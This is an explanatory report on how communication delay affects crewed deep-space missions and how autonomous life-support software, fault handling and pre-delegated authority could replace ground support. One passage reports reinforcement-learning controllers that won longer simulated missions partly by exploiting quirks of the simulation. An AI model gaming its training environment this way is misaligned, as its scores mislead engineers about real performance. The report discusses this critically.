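Even a delay of seconds can disrupt step-by-step help for a crew. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13's main spacecraft in 1970, the crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. Mission control believed one of the main spacecraft's fuel cells had only 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and transfer the navigation data from the main spacecraft's computer. The transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes.

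Controllers shortened the procedure as they went along. The capsule communicator, who speaks to the crew for mission control, read out which steps to do and which to skip, and an astronaut repeated them to make sure he had understood. Another astronaut then asked how he could tell if the fuel cell was failing. The communicator promised to find out and went on with the next instruction.

Parisi and colleagues reproduce a short stretch of conversation in which the communicator speaks seven times and receives seven replies. The signal's round trip took about 3 seconds. If it had taken 14 seconds, the longest delay expected on the Artemis surface missions, the seven exchanges would have taken 77 seconds longer, and fifty such exchanges would have taken nine minutes longer, half the time available. With a 5-second round trip, fifty exchanges would have taken less than two minutes longer.

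Parisi and colleagues think the start-up might have broken down anywhere in this range. At the lower end, the lost time alone would hardly have been enough to cause that. Three astronauts were talking to one communicator, and a longer delay would more likely have caused problems by making their questions and his answers overlap.

People on the ground also correct small mistakes before they cause damage. On Apollo 16, the communicator noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other to secure them before they caught on something. Later he stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. With a delay of several seconds, warnings like these could arrive after the mistake.

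### Experiments with a delayed link

*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a NASA study of how communication delay affects spaceflight personnel. In May and June 2012, four crews of four worked in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat in Houston, supported by eight flight controllers. Each crew's commander had flown in space, and the other members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. They had two hours for 12 activities, such as changing air filters, moving water between tanks and inspecting exercise equipment. Some runs went to plan. In others, a water valve stuck open and a power converter failed, or a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

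The researchers compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds. They did five runs at each delay with tools like those on the ISS, then repeated the runs with newer decision aids. They also tried delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds, as on a lunar mission, but left out those results because they could not separate the effects of delay and training.

Crews completed on average only one activity fewer with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay, a smaller loss than the researchers had expected. But with the ISS-style tools, their average workload rating rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale, on which 4 or more calls for reducing the workload. Crews and controllers also found it harder to coordinate. One crew member described writing everything down because a request to repeat a message might arrive minutes later, when the details were forgotten. When crews used the decision aids, their workload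 did not rise with the delay. However, they always used the aids after doing the same type of run without them, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

These results do not show that a crew could have handled the cooling loop failure. The simulation involved fairly simple systems on a quiet day in the middle of a voyage. Crew members did most of the work by hand while controllers advised them, so delays in that advice hindered them relatively little. The longest delay tested was less than a quarter of the maximum between Earth and Mars.

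Fischer and Mosier studied how teams solve problems together in four papers between 2013 and 2023, always with a one-way delay of five minutes. Parisi and colleagues cite the earliest of these among several studies in which communication between crew and ground deteriorated under delay. They also quote a 2013 review by Rader and colleagues, who found that in an emergency, a crew and mission control separated by a delay quickly come to understand the situation differently and act on those different understandings. Kintz and colleagues warned in 2016 that experiments in unrealistic settings may underestimate the harm from delay, especially in complex, dangerous or unexpected situations.

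A 2024 systematic review shows that little of this research matches the conditions crews will face. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, collected 117 papers and kept 22 that tested how two people or groups worked together over a delay. Of the 32 results in those papers, 28 involved one-way delays between 30 seconds and 22 minutes, and three involved delays of less than two seconds. Only one, at five seconds, fell within the range expected for lunar missions. In that study, air traffic controllers talking to the pilots of unmanned aircraft found a five-second delay less acceptable than a one-second delay.

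In its preliminary results, the review found no study of problem-solving at the full 22-minute delay. Simulated missions had used 20-minute delays before 2012, but Frank and colleagues note that none of the earlier exercises they compared with their own included a system failure. As of 2024, therefore, no one had tested the situation that matters most for a Mars crew, a complicated failure when Earth is at its farthest.

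### Which tasks move on board

In the absence of such tests, NASA researchers still rely on the notional thresholds that Parisi and colleagues drew from past incidents. Wu has since added examples and indicated what the ground could still do at each stage. All the delays in this table are round trips:

| Round-trip delay | What the crew takes over | Example | What remains for the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
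| Near zero | Very little | Present ISS operations | Commands, guidance, decision support and problem-solving |
| About 3 seconds | Piloting | Apollo 11's manual landing | Guidance, decision support and problem-solving |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex tasks without live support | Ultrasound scans, assembly and maintenance | Decision support and problem-solving |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Urgent decisions | Restarting a critical system after an unexpected shutdown | Problem-solving |
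| About 10 minutes | Running the vehicle | Diagnosing a dangerous failure of unknown origin | Analysis and strategy |

The last two rows cover the cooling loop failure, one for the restart and one for the valve diagnosis. A crew on the way to Mars would have to do both.

At least one experiment casts doubt on the row for 5 to 10 seconds. Frank and colleagues cite a study in which people without ultrasound expertise, guided by an expert through a scan, still obtained high-quality images with a delay of up to five seconds. A patient lying still can wait a few seconds for the next instruction, but Apollo 13's crew had a fuel cell running down. The threshold for a task therefore depends on its time to criticality and the number of exchanges it needs, as well as on the delay.

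The Autonomous Mission Operations runs had round-trip delays of 100 seconds and 10 minutes, so they fall in the last two rows. The crews managed well, but mostly on tasks that were already theirs. It is therefore still unclear whether four people, or the onboard software, can take over the jobs that controllers do now.

### How NASA rates the risk

NASA tracks about 30 risks to people in spaceflight and scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence. One is the risk that a crew with less support from Earth cannot respond adequately to an unexpected critical malfunction or carry out safety-critical procedures. The 2022 slides by Buckland and colleagues give it the highest likelihood score, 5, for every type of mission. The consequence score is 2 in low Earth orbit, 3 for missions to the lunar surface, 4 for a preparatory Mars mission of less than a year and 5 for a mission to Mars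 itself lasting 730 to 1,224 days. NASA accepts the risk in low Earth orbit, where help is close, but rates it as high for missions to the lunar surface and Mars.

Flight records support the likelihood score. At 1.7 incidents a year, the probability of at least one in 30 days is 13%, which agrees with Buckland and colleagues' estimate of more than 10% even for missions shorter than 30 days. They call the evidence for the risk extensive, but there is more evidence on how often equipment fails than on what happens when a crew has to manage alone. In 2021, Gore and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically measured how reduced ground support affects performance. The consequence scores for Mars therefore depend largely on expert judgement.

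NASA has since renamed the risk. The current description, *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* (last updated in September 2025), contains the same warning but no score.

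## How automatic life support control works

Four astronauts cannot do everything that mission control does for the ISS, so software on a Mars spacecraft would have to do some of it. On the ISS, conventional controllers already run the individual machines that clean the air and recycle the water, according to *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019). The station has no supervisory software to coordinate those machines, so people do it.

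### From a single valve to the whole vehicle

At the bottom are sensors, which measure quantities such as pressure and temperature, and the valves, fans, pumps and heaters that change them. A local controller connects the two. It compares a reading with a set point, the value that the equipment should maintain, and acts on the difference, or error. A thermostat does this by switching a heater on or off. For smoother control, engineers commonly use a PID controller, named after its three terms (proportional, integral and derivative):

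correction = P × error + I × error accumulated over time + D × rate of change of the error

Engineers choose the weights of the three terms, P, I and D. If the cabin is 2 °C too warm, the P term increases the cooling in proportion to the error. By itself it could leave the cabin slightly too warm, because the cooling weakens as the error shrinks. The I term keeps growing until the error is gone, and the D term eases off the cooling when the temperature is already falling fast. With badly chosen weights, the temperature swings back and forth around the set point.

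Such a control rule works only within a certain range of conditions. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues recommend that a controller detect when conditions have left that range and alert the layer above it.

The next layer is the subsystem controller, which runs a whole machine. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes a carbon dioxide removal unit with four beds of absorbent material. One pair cleans the air while heat regenerates the other, and the pairs swap roles several times a day. The subsystem controller has to operate the valves, heaters and blower in the right order.

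A life support supervisor would sit above the subsystem controllers. In supervisory control, a higher controller, human or software, sets goals and limits for lower ones instead of moving each valve itself. Life support needs this because the machines supply one another. One splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, which the crew breathes, and another combines the hydrogen with captured carbon dioxide to make water again. If carbon dioxide removal slows down, a supervisor can slow the other two machines so that the tanks between them neither overflow nor run dry.

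At the top level, a vehicle system manager would coordinate life support with power, cooling, communications and the spacecraft's other systems. Badger calls this software a major need for deep-space missions.

Commands pass down through the layers and information passes up. Badger proposes that each layer deal with the faults it can handle. A layer that can't handle a fault puts its equipment into a safe state and sends data and a recommendation to the layer above. The vehicle system manager receives a report of every fault, however minor. Higher layers cover more of the system in less detail. In Biswas and colleagues' design, these layers use the average behaviour of each machine, because a detailed model of the whole habitat would take too much computing.

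### One stuck valve

Fault detection, isolation and recovery means noticing a fault, finding the failed part, and restoring the function or making it safe. Suppose a valve sticks in the carbon dioxide removal unit of the four-person, 100 cubic metre cabin used in the earlier examples. The valve, timings and responses are illustrative. Every four hours, the valve should switch cabin air from the pair of beds that is full of carbon dioxide to the pair that heat has just regenerated. This time it doesn't move, so air keeps flowing through the full beds and comes out with as much carbon dioxide as it had going in.

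Ten minutes after a valve sticks, carbon dioxide in the cabin has risen by only about 0.1 mmHg, which could equally be caused by someone exercising. A position sensor on the valve gives a much earlier warning, because its reading does not change after the subsystem controller sends a command.

That reading shows that something is wrong but not which part has failed. Two further measurements separate the three likeliest causes:

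| Reading | Valve stuck | Valve moved, position sensor failed | No power to valve motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported position | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Airflow through the regenerated beds | None | Normal | None |
| Current drawn by the motor | Normal or high | Normal | None |

Isolation software often does this by comparing the readings with a model of the equipment. Since the airflow and current sensors can also fail, the answer is sometimes only a probability. Jones describes a 2018 design by UTC Aerospace Systems for a deep-space habitat. The company's engineers examined seven techniques for isolating faults and chose Bayesian networks, which calculate how likely each cause is from the evidence available.

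To recover, the controller can repeat the command and then reset the circuit breaker that feeds the motor. Badger suggests restarting a failed computer as many times as possible before the failure takes effect, then switching to a spare. The same rule would suit the valve. If the cabin starts at 2 mmHg, it takes 83 minutes to reach 3 mmHg, so five minutes of retries use little of that time. If the retries fail, the life support supervisor starts a spare unit, and the vehicle system manager frees power for it by switching off something less important. Without a spare, the crew has to free or replace the valve.

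Meanwhile, the controller must keep the heater off as the safing step, because the full beds are still open to the cabin. They hold four hours of the crew's carbon dioxide, about 0.69 kg. Heating the beds would release it and raise its partial pressure in the cabin from 2 to 4.9 mmHg, a level at which astronauts have reported fatigue and nausea.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm in two ways. If the valve is stuck but the software attributes the fault to the position sensor, it continues as though the valve had moved, turning on the heater and releasing the gas. If only the sensor has failed but the software attributes the fault to the valve, it shuts down a healthy unit. Carbon dioxide then begins to rise, and the crew has 83 minutes to take apart a valve that doesn't need repair. A cautious rule would keep the heater off whenever the reported position is wrong, but leave the air flowing until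 other readings show which part has failed. If the valve works, the unit loses only a few minutes of heating.

The lower layer can also compensate for a slow fault so well that the fault stays hidden until it is serious. Biswas and colleagues imagine a carbon dioxide removal unit in a lunar habitat that starts to use more power. Its controller compensates by lowering the heater temperature slightly and adjusting the blower and pump. The software does not establish until day ten that an outlet line is partly blocked and a bed is leaking. This risk is a good reason for Badger's rule that every fault be reported upwards.

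The rest of the example shows why the software also needs information from people. The planner schedules a two-day repair and moves a spacewalk from day 18 to day 20. The commander objects because the spacewalk includes an experiment that depends on the positions of the Earth and the Moon, which the planner has no data about. The planner then produces another plan, in which the crew skips exercise until after the spacewalk and does the repair later.

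### Emergencies on the ISS

The ISS relies heavily on people in an emergency. According to Badger, the crew must respond immediately to a fire. Pressure sensors in the modules, or the astronauts themselves, detect a rapid loss of pressure. Sensors in the cooling system can reveal a break in a heat exchanger that would let ammonia into the cabin, but the station depends on the crew to recognise other toxic spills.

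Badger does not count the fire detection system as a control on the fire hazard, because the station's design and materials control it. The detectors are also prone to false alarms from dust stirred up by the crew. If software stopped the ventilation at every smoke alarm, dust alone could deprive the crew of the airflow it needs.

For an empty ship, Badger recommends software that detects and isolates emergencies by itself. Once people are on board, engineers would have to disable or change any automatic response that could endanger the crew or block their retreat to a safe part of the ship. For example, a hatch that closes automatically limits the damage from a leak, but it could trap someone on the wrong side.

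### Two long tests on the ground

In 1997, four people lived for 91 days in a closed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Wheat in a second chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and physical and chemical equipment supplied the other three. Software called 3T, for "three-tier", managed the flow of gas between the crew, the wheat, an airlock, several tanks and an incinerator that burned the crew's solid waste. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes this test and a later one with a water recovery system.

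The tiers of 3T divide the work by type of reasoning. The bottom tier contains the control loops. The middle tier selects a procedure to suit the situation and checks whether it worked. In an example from Dorais and colleagues, it turns on a heater and, if the temperature does not rise, turns on a second one. The top tier plans tasks over days or weeks, such as harvesting wheat or burning waste. People wrote the rules for all three tiers, so 3T was not a learned component.

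The software ran around the clock for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had worked at the control console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With 3T, they needed six to eight hours a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each harvest and replanting. With an incineration every four days, the total was 17 to 20 hours a week. The saving is probably smaller than the difference between these totals, because Dorais and colleagues describe the earlier shifts as general work on the life support systems, while the later hours cover only the gas transfer.

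*Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats*, an abstract by Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998), states that the software handled routine operation and expected anomalies and left exceptional or novel situations to people. In practice, engineers also had to calibrate sensors, transfer data logs three times a week, reconfigure data connections for the incinerator and adjust the control strategies. Some of the wheat died when nutrients leached away, so people planted more and corrected the nutrient balance by hand.

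Engineers could replace any tier with manual control, and the software kept monitoring without overwriting their commands. They also suspended automatic carbon dioxide injection when someone was in the plant chamber, because it would have been dangerous to that person even if the software regulated the wheat's air well.

The water system was larger, with more than 200 sensors and actuators. It used microbes, a membrane, evaporation and a final polishing stage to turn wastewater into drinking water. According to Schreckenghost and colleagues, the control software ran 98.75% of the time over the 12 months from spring 2001 to spring 2002. Jones reports 16 months of autonomous operation, apparently counting a longer period. One engineer at a time supervised the system, checking it remotely three or four times a day and going to the laboratory when something went wrong. Microbes clogged the biological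 processor, and someone had to remove a layer of the colony by hand. In the two tests, people also had to deal with failed computers, slow networks and faulty data collection.

These tests are good evidence that software can do routine work for months, but little was at stake in them. 3T managed the wheat's share of the oxygen in a chamber on the ground, with engineers on hand day and night, and nobody depended on the water system. The water software was also not running for 1.25% of the year, or about 110 hours. A full tank could cover such interruptions, but a cabin without carbon dioxide removal reaches NASA's limit in under two hours.

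3T was also hard to change. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian write in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* that even small changes to the equipment or the goals required significant recoding, and that engineers had to stop the software just to recalibrate a sensor. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that a sensor could be taken offline without impeding control, so the two accounts, which share some authors, are not fully consistent.

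### Managing a whole habitat

A later NASA project tested a vehicle system manager on a simulated habitat with no crew. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the manager ran the habitat through a 55-minute eclipse. The simulation reproduced the power distribution and air equipment in detail, but other systems more roughly. The manager monitored 208 quantities, could detect and respond to 159 faults, and handled plans of 312 steps. Thirteen pieces of equipment needed power, under rules such as a 30-minute limit on how long a system could stay off. The software made a new plan every five minutes, or sooner if a fault occurred.

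The team ran eight scenarios, some with faults, and later expanded the simulation to 24 pieces of equipment and about 50 operating rules. The fault list was still short, whereas a diagnostic model that the same project built for the Orion capsule covers about 5,000 faults.

Frank also reports a seven-month test in orbit, in which ISS astronauts used planning and diagnostic software to manage some laptops and a water quality instrument that ground staff normally manage. Together, the crew and the software managed the instrument's activities successfully 88% of the time. This is some of the most realistic evidence available, since astronauts used real equipment in space. But the software was advising people, work on the instrument could usually wait, and an 88% success rate would be far too low for carbon dioxide removal.

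For a more demanding test, engineers need a simulation in which faults spread and repairs take effect. *HabSim* (Vaccino, Lund and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 studies, only four of which cover the spread, detection, diagnosis and repair of faults. The paper's simulator models a fire in a lunar habitat, including its effects on other systems and the work of putting it out. It can repeat a scenario many times with random variations. Engineers can use the simulator to test controllers, but it does not itself show that any controller is safe.

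### Controllers that learned in simulation

Kortenkamp and colleagues turned to machine learning because hand-written rules adapted poorly. They expected life support to be difficult for machine learning because actions have delayed effects and the system changes as filters clog and plants grow. A learning controller also cannot experiment freely on equipment that keeps people alive.

They therefore built a simplified simulation in which a controller divided a fixed supply of energy among air, water and food production. Each step represented about an hour. If the air equipment received less than a quarter of a unit of energy, it produced no clean air until it had received enough energy for three consecutive steps. The mission ended if the crew went too long without enough air, water or food. The controller's goal was the longest mission, the most scientific work, or a combination of the two.

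Researchers tested reinforcement learning on a simulated habitat. In this method, software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours actions that lead to high scores. They also tested a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best strategies found so far. A multi-step version of the genetic algorithm did much better than the standard form of either method. But the simulation did not balance the mass of material going in and out, so a high-scoring strategy could have relied on air or water that a real habitat would not have.

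Jones summarises two reinforcement learning studies from 2004. Klein and colleagues' controller kept a simulated mission going longer than an expert-designed controller did, partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, where a small change in input has a disproportionate effect. In the other study, Quasny and Pyeatt's controller learned to run water recovery so well that lack of water no longer ended the mission.

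Klein and colleagues' result is impressive, but a strategy that exploits the details of a simulation works in a spacecraft only if the spacecraft shares those details. According to Jones, in later work in Japan, controllers based on reinforcement learning needed training beforehand, particularly for emergencies, and responded to a malfunction with a time lag.

Kortenkamp and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, in which engineers could have a learning program search for good strategies, then study the results and write the flight software themselves. That would avoid some of the difficulty of verifying a learned controller or building a separate monitor to constrain it.

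### Why the ISS never got its supervisor

NASA did plan supervisory control for the station. From 1989 to 1991, its Marshall Space Flight Center worked with Boeing and the University of Alabama in Huntsville on automation for Space Station Freedom, the predecessor of the ISS. They proposed four layers of control, similar to those described above. NASA reduced the scope of Freedom in 1991 and based the ISS life support system on Freedom's subsystems. During the design work of the early 1990s, engineers found supervisory control infeasible and left it for a later upgrade. Once the equipment was in orbit, it had so many problems that NASA focused on making the individual machines more reliable and easier to repair.

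Jones blames the small number of life support systems. Engineers have improved car controls over decades and across about a billion vehicles, whereas the ISS has the only operational life support system of its kind. Nobody had enough units or money to redesign it repeatedly.

Badger gives another reason, which applies to crewed spacecraft in general. Designers had software handle faults during launch and re-entry, when people could not react in time. In orbit, the crew or the ground usually could, and leaving fault isolation and recovery to them made the software simpler and cheaper and reduced the computers' size, weight and power consumption. That was a reasonable choice for a station with a nearly continuous radio link, but the communication delay on the way to Mars removes its main justification.

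The water recovery system went through a similar change. Its detailed 2004 specification required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery. Jones reports that NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement, but doesn't give the technical details. One likely difficulty is that such software is hard to add late. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2005 study Jones summarises, argued that engineers must design closed-loop equipment and its control software together, because the software imposes requirements on the hardware. For instance, a diagnosis like the one for the stuck valve requires an airflow sensor.

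### Simple or advanced control

In 2003, Boulanger and Jones argued that life support does not need advanced control. According to Jones's summary of their paper, simple, reliable, low-level methods are adequate, and advanced ones add complexity, with more components that can fail, without clearly making the system more reliable. Jones adds that a large buffer, such as a tank or a big volume of air, reduces the need for close control. In a 1966 test with people in a closed chamber, the chamber itself was the buffer for oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity.

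Biswas and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that on a long mission the machines interact in too many ways, and that communication delays and blackouts leave the spacecraft without the help it would otherwise get from Earth. They also see large buffers as a burden that better control could reduce. In a 90-day simulation of a lunar habitat, their layered controller kept stored carbon dioxide below 1.4 kg and the oxygen tank close to 10 kg. However, they did not report how a simpler controller would have done in the same habitat, so the simulation doesn't show how much the advanced control reduced the buffers.

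A small buffer leaves little time to respond to a failure. Four crew members who exercise use 4.3 kg of oxygen a day at NASA's rate, so a 10 kg tank lasts them a little over two days if production stops. They would need 52 kg of oxygen to outlast a diagnosis as long as the 12-day cooling loop failure of 2013, and 87 kg to outlast a 20-day solar conjunction, not counting the tanks. The case for simple control of the oxygen supply is strong on a spacecraft that can carry this much, but weaker on one that recycles nearly everything and has little mass to spare. Jones acknowledges that tighter recycling and smaller buffers would require more capable control, although he considers reliability the more urgent problem.

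Buffers help much less with carbon dioxide and cabin pressure, where a fault can leave the crew only minutes or a few hours to respond. Such faults do not necessarily favour advanced control either, because the first response is often simple, such as closing a valve or starting a spare unit. A fixed rule can trigger that response within limits people set beforehand, and engineers can test such a rule far more thoroughly than a planner with 312 steps.

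Without ground staff, a crew needs more help with diagnosis than with control. The specialists who spent 12 days on the cooling loop were needed to find out why its temperature regulation had failed, not to regulate the temperature from minute to minute. Software that helps a crew diagnose faults has to be advanced, but when a fault develops slowly, it can advise and leave the decision to people, who have time to check its reasoning and often to ask Earth.

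The hardest cases are faults that are both urgent and unfamiliar, as the cooling loop failure was in its first hours. A fixed rule may not cover them, and the crew may not have time to check an advanced program's diagnosis. Neither side of the dispute has shown that its approach can handle such a fault. In the 3T tests, people were responsible for novel situations, and the vehicle system manager responded to faults its engineers had listed in advance.

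## Deciding in advance what the software may do

When a life support fault leaves no time to ask anyone, people can control the response only by deciding beforehand what the software may do. The software's delegated authority is the set of actions it may take without asking, along with the conditions attached to them. An instruction such as "close the valve if pressure falls" is too vague because it doesn't specify how far the pressure must fall, what happens if two sensors disagree, or whether the valve may close when it supplies an astronaut's only air.

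According to Eurasia Review, a robotic mission's authorisation should specify the region or flight path in which the software may act, the permitted kinds of action, the scientific priorities, the reserves to protect, the conditions for recovering from a fault, and the decisions that need fresh approval. For example, a rover that loses track of its position may resume its route once approved checks have recovered the position, because resuming it is still part of the original assignment. The rover would need a new authorisation to drive into terrain that nobody has assessed.

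### A permission for cabin pressure

Life support needs much the same parts. The 100 cubic metre cabin from the earlier examples, with four people on board, is now divided into two equal modules joined by a hatch. The ship carries 100 kg of stored air. All the figures and rules here are illustrative.

| Part of the authority | Rule for cabin pressure |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Close valves and hatches between modules, release stored air, vent air to space |
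| State limits | Keep occupied modules between 70 and 103 kPa, with oxygen below 25% of the air |
| Protected reserve | Leave 60 kg of stored air untouched |
| Preconditions | Act only if two of three pressure sensors agree and no planned pressure change is under way |
| Expiry | After 30 days without renewal, or if the sensors that locate the crew fail, only releasing stored air remains permitted |
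| Reserved decisions | The crew decides whether to use the reserve; crew and Earth together decide whether to give up a module for good |

The reserve is enough to refill one empty module after a repair. The software may use the other 40 kg. A hole of one square centimetre loses 1.4 kg of air a minute, so the software can hold the cabin at full pressure for 28 minutes before it reaches the reserve. That is long enough for a crew that needs 15 minutes to respond. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, advice from Earth would arrive too late, because a message and its reply take 40 minutes. The engineer who sets the size of the reserve therefore also decides whether Earth can advise in time.

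Expiring permissions need more care on a crewed spacecraft than on a rover, which can stop when its permission runs out. If every permission to protect the cabin lapsed on day 30, a leak that night would trigger no automatic response. In the example, the software instead keeps permission to take only the least dangerous action.

How much freedom the software should have depends on how soon someone must act and whether the action is reversible:

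| Action | Time to act | Reversible? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut a hatch with someone behind it, after a 10 cm² hole opens | 3 minutes | For a few seconds | Crew; software only at a preset pressure |
| Vent gas after a supply valve sticks open | 5 minutes | No, the gas is lost | Software, up to 3 kg |
| Isolate an empty module with a 1 cm² hole | 31 minutes | Yes, after a repair, using up to 60 kg of air | Software, which then informs the crew |
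| Ration oxygen after production stops | 2 days | Yes, at any time | Crew, with advice from Earth |

The time given for each of the two holes is how long the cabin pressure takes to fall to 70 kPa with the hatch open. The stuck valve adds half a kilogram of gas a minute, which raises the pressure from 101 kPa to NASA's maximum of 103 kPa in about five minutes. The oxygen comes from a 10 kg tank, which lasts 2.3 days if all four people exercise and 3.2 days if they rest, so rationing can begin by cancelling exercise.

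Leaving urgent actions to software and irreversible ones to people works for rationing oxygen and isolating an empty module. It doesn't settle who should decide on venting or shutting the hatch, which are both urgent and irreversible. Venting does little harm, since it loses only 3 kg of gas, but shutting the hatch can kill someone.

### The hatch

Suppose a hole of ten square centimetres, about 36 mm across, opens in one module while an astronaut is working there and her three colleagues are in the other. While the hatch stays open, the pressure in both modules falls to 70 kPa in three minutes, 55 kPa in five, and 39 kPa in eight. At 39 kPa, the pressure at an altitude of about 7,400 metres, someone who is not used to it can become unable to act within minutes. Shutting the hatch protects the three colleagues, but it leaves the astronaut with half as much air, so the pressure around her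 falls twice as fast.

She has three minutes to get out if the software shuts the hatch at 70 kPa, and five if it waits until 55 kPa. Waiting until 55 kPa exposes the others to air as thin as it is at an altitude of nearly 4,900 metres, and refilling their module afterwards takes 27 kg of air instead of 18.

An engineer who enters 70 or 55 in a table is deciding how much danger three people should face to improve one person's chances. She may make that choice years before the crew is selected. Suppose the extra two minutes raise the trapped astronaut's chance of escape from 50% to 80%. If the aim is to minimise expected deaths, waiting is right if it adds less than 10 percentage points to each of the others' risk of dying. Given the same figures, an engineer who believed that a crew should never lock anyone out would choose a lower pressure, and one who put the ship's survival first would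 choose a higher one. Better measurements of the leak would not settle their disagreement.

The crew also cannot easily correct the choice afterwards. Suppose the hatch is 80 cm across and the air in the intact module presses it against its seal. If it shuts at 70 kPa, the pressure on the leaking side drops by 2.7 kPa in ten seconds, and the force holding the hatch shut is then about 1,400 newtons, the weight of 140 kg on Earth. A valve could equalise the pressure so that the hatch would open, but the crew's remaining air would then flow into the leak.

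Engineers can at least leave the judgement to the crew. The threshold is a number in a table, so the four astronauts could choose it together during training and change it during the voyage, after people on Earth had checked the new value for errors. The software could also announce that it is about to shut the hatch and let anyone on either side postpone this until the pressure reaches the threshold. An emergency pressure suit in each module would make the choice less terrible. If the software could not determine whether a module was empty, it would have to treat the module as occupied, and more air would escape before the hatch was sealed.

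### No state is safe in every situation

The standard response to a serious problem on a robotic spacecraft is safe mode. When the onboard fault protection can't solve a problem, it switches off all nonessential systems, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions.

Even an uncrewed spacecraft should not always wait for help from Earth after a fault. New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Its team had it working normally again within a few days, although a message and its reply took about nine hours. For the flyby itself, the team had arranged for the fault protection to return to the observing schedule after a fault, because the spacecraft would have passed Pluto before help arrived.

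According to Eurasia Review, a capsule entering the atmosphere has to keep guiding and stabilising itself, reject invalid inputs and follow contingency plans that engineers qualified beforehand.

A crewed cabin can pause some functions, but not for long. For instance, stopping the oxygen supply during a fire avoids feeding the flames. In the example cabin, four people who exercise lower the partial pressure of oxygen by about 1 mmHg an hour. The supply can safely stay off for about five hours before the pressure falls from the middle of NASA's target range to the bottom, after which leaving it off becomes a hazard.

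The delegated authority therefore has to specify a fallback for each situation, how long it remains safe and what follows it. It also has to settle conflicts, such as when sealing a module would contain a leak but cut off the only working carbon dioxide remover.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers often summarise delegated authority as a single level on a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In its commonly quoted form, it has ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7, it acts and then reports. At level 8, it reports only if asked, and at level 9, only if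 it decides to. At level 10, it acts alone and ignores people.

A signal delay can put the same software at different levels for different people, but the scale refers to only one human. If a program allows five minutes for a veto, it is at level 6 for the crew. For controllers whose signals take 20 minutes each way, it is at level 7, because their veto would arrive 35 minutes too late.

The word "autonomous" has a similar problem. NASA's technical requirements for crewed spacecraft (2023) define it as able to operate without any system on Earth. By that definition, a ship whose astronauts turned every valve by hand could be autonomous. *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations* (Zaccarine, 2024) likewise treats the habitat and its crew as one autonomous system.

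The European space standard on operability, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, grades how independently a spacecraft carries out its mission. At level E1, people on the ground control it, and the onboard software handles only safety problems. At E2, it follows a schedule of commands that people prepared on the ground. At E3, it adapts its operations to events on board. At E4, it receives goals and works out how to achieve them. The standard grades the handling of faults separately. At F1, the spacecraft can put itself into a safe configuration. At F2, it can also resume normal operations.

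These levels help estimate how much work remains for the ground. They do not show whether a permission is acceptable, because they leave out state limits, reserves, expiry, reversibility and who could be hurt. A hatch that shuts automatically at 70 kPa is a simple safety response that would fit on a spacecraft at E1, the lowest level, while an E4 spacecraft that plans its own photographs endangers nobody. F1 is of limited use for a cabin whose safe configuration lasts only five hours.

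### What NASA's rules require

NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft require that the ship be able to keep the crew alive without help and that the crew be able to overrule its software. According to NASA's software handbook, functions needed to keep people alive must not depend on communication with Earth or on action by the crew. A leak response that always waited for an astronaut to press a button would not meet this requirement. Designers should also consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated.

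The override rule, requirement 4.4.2, gives the crew the ability to "manually override higher level software control and automation". Its examples are automatic aborts and changes of configuration or mode. The rule applies when the transition to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

That exception covers harm from the handover itself, which could destroy the vehicle during a launch abort, but not harm from what the crew does next. Taking manual control of a closed hatch does no harm until someone opens it, so on a plain reading the crew must have the override, even though using it could kill them. NASA's definition of a catastrophic event includes the death or permanent disability of a single crew member, so leaving the hatch shut could be catastrophic too, and the rule does not rank one death against three.

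Both provisions come from NASA directive NPR 8705.2. In December 2023, NASA moved the directive's technical requirements, unchanged, into a new standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. It put off many comments from its own experts to a later revision, meant to align the standard with the agency's plans for the Moon and Mars. NASA's list of directives gives the edition as NPR 8705.2C, with an expiry date of 10 July 2025. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) covers missions beyond Earth orbit, and its revision history records a clarification of the autonomy requirement.

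NASA-STD-8719.29 also requires compliance with NASA-STD-3001, the agency's health and habitability standard. NASA approved the current version of that standard's second volume, Revision F, in July 2026 (NASA, 2026). The life support brief based on NASA-STD-3001 includes a more specific override, which lets the crew pause a change in cabin pressure within 1 psi.

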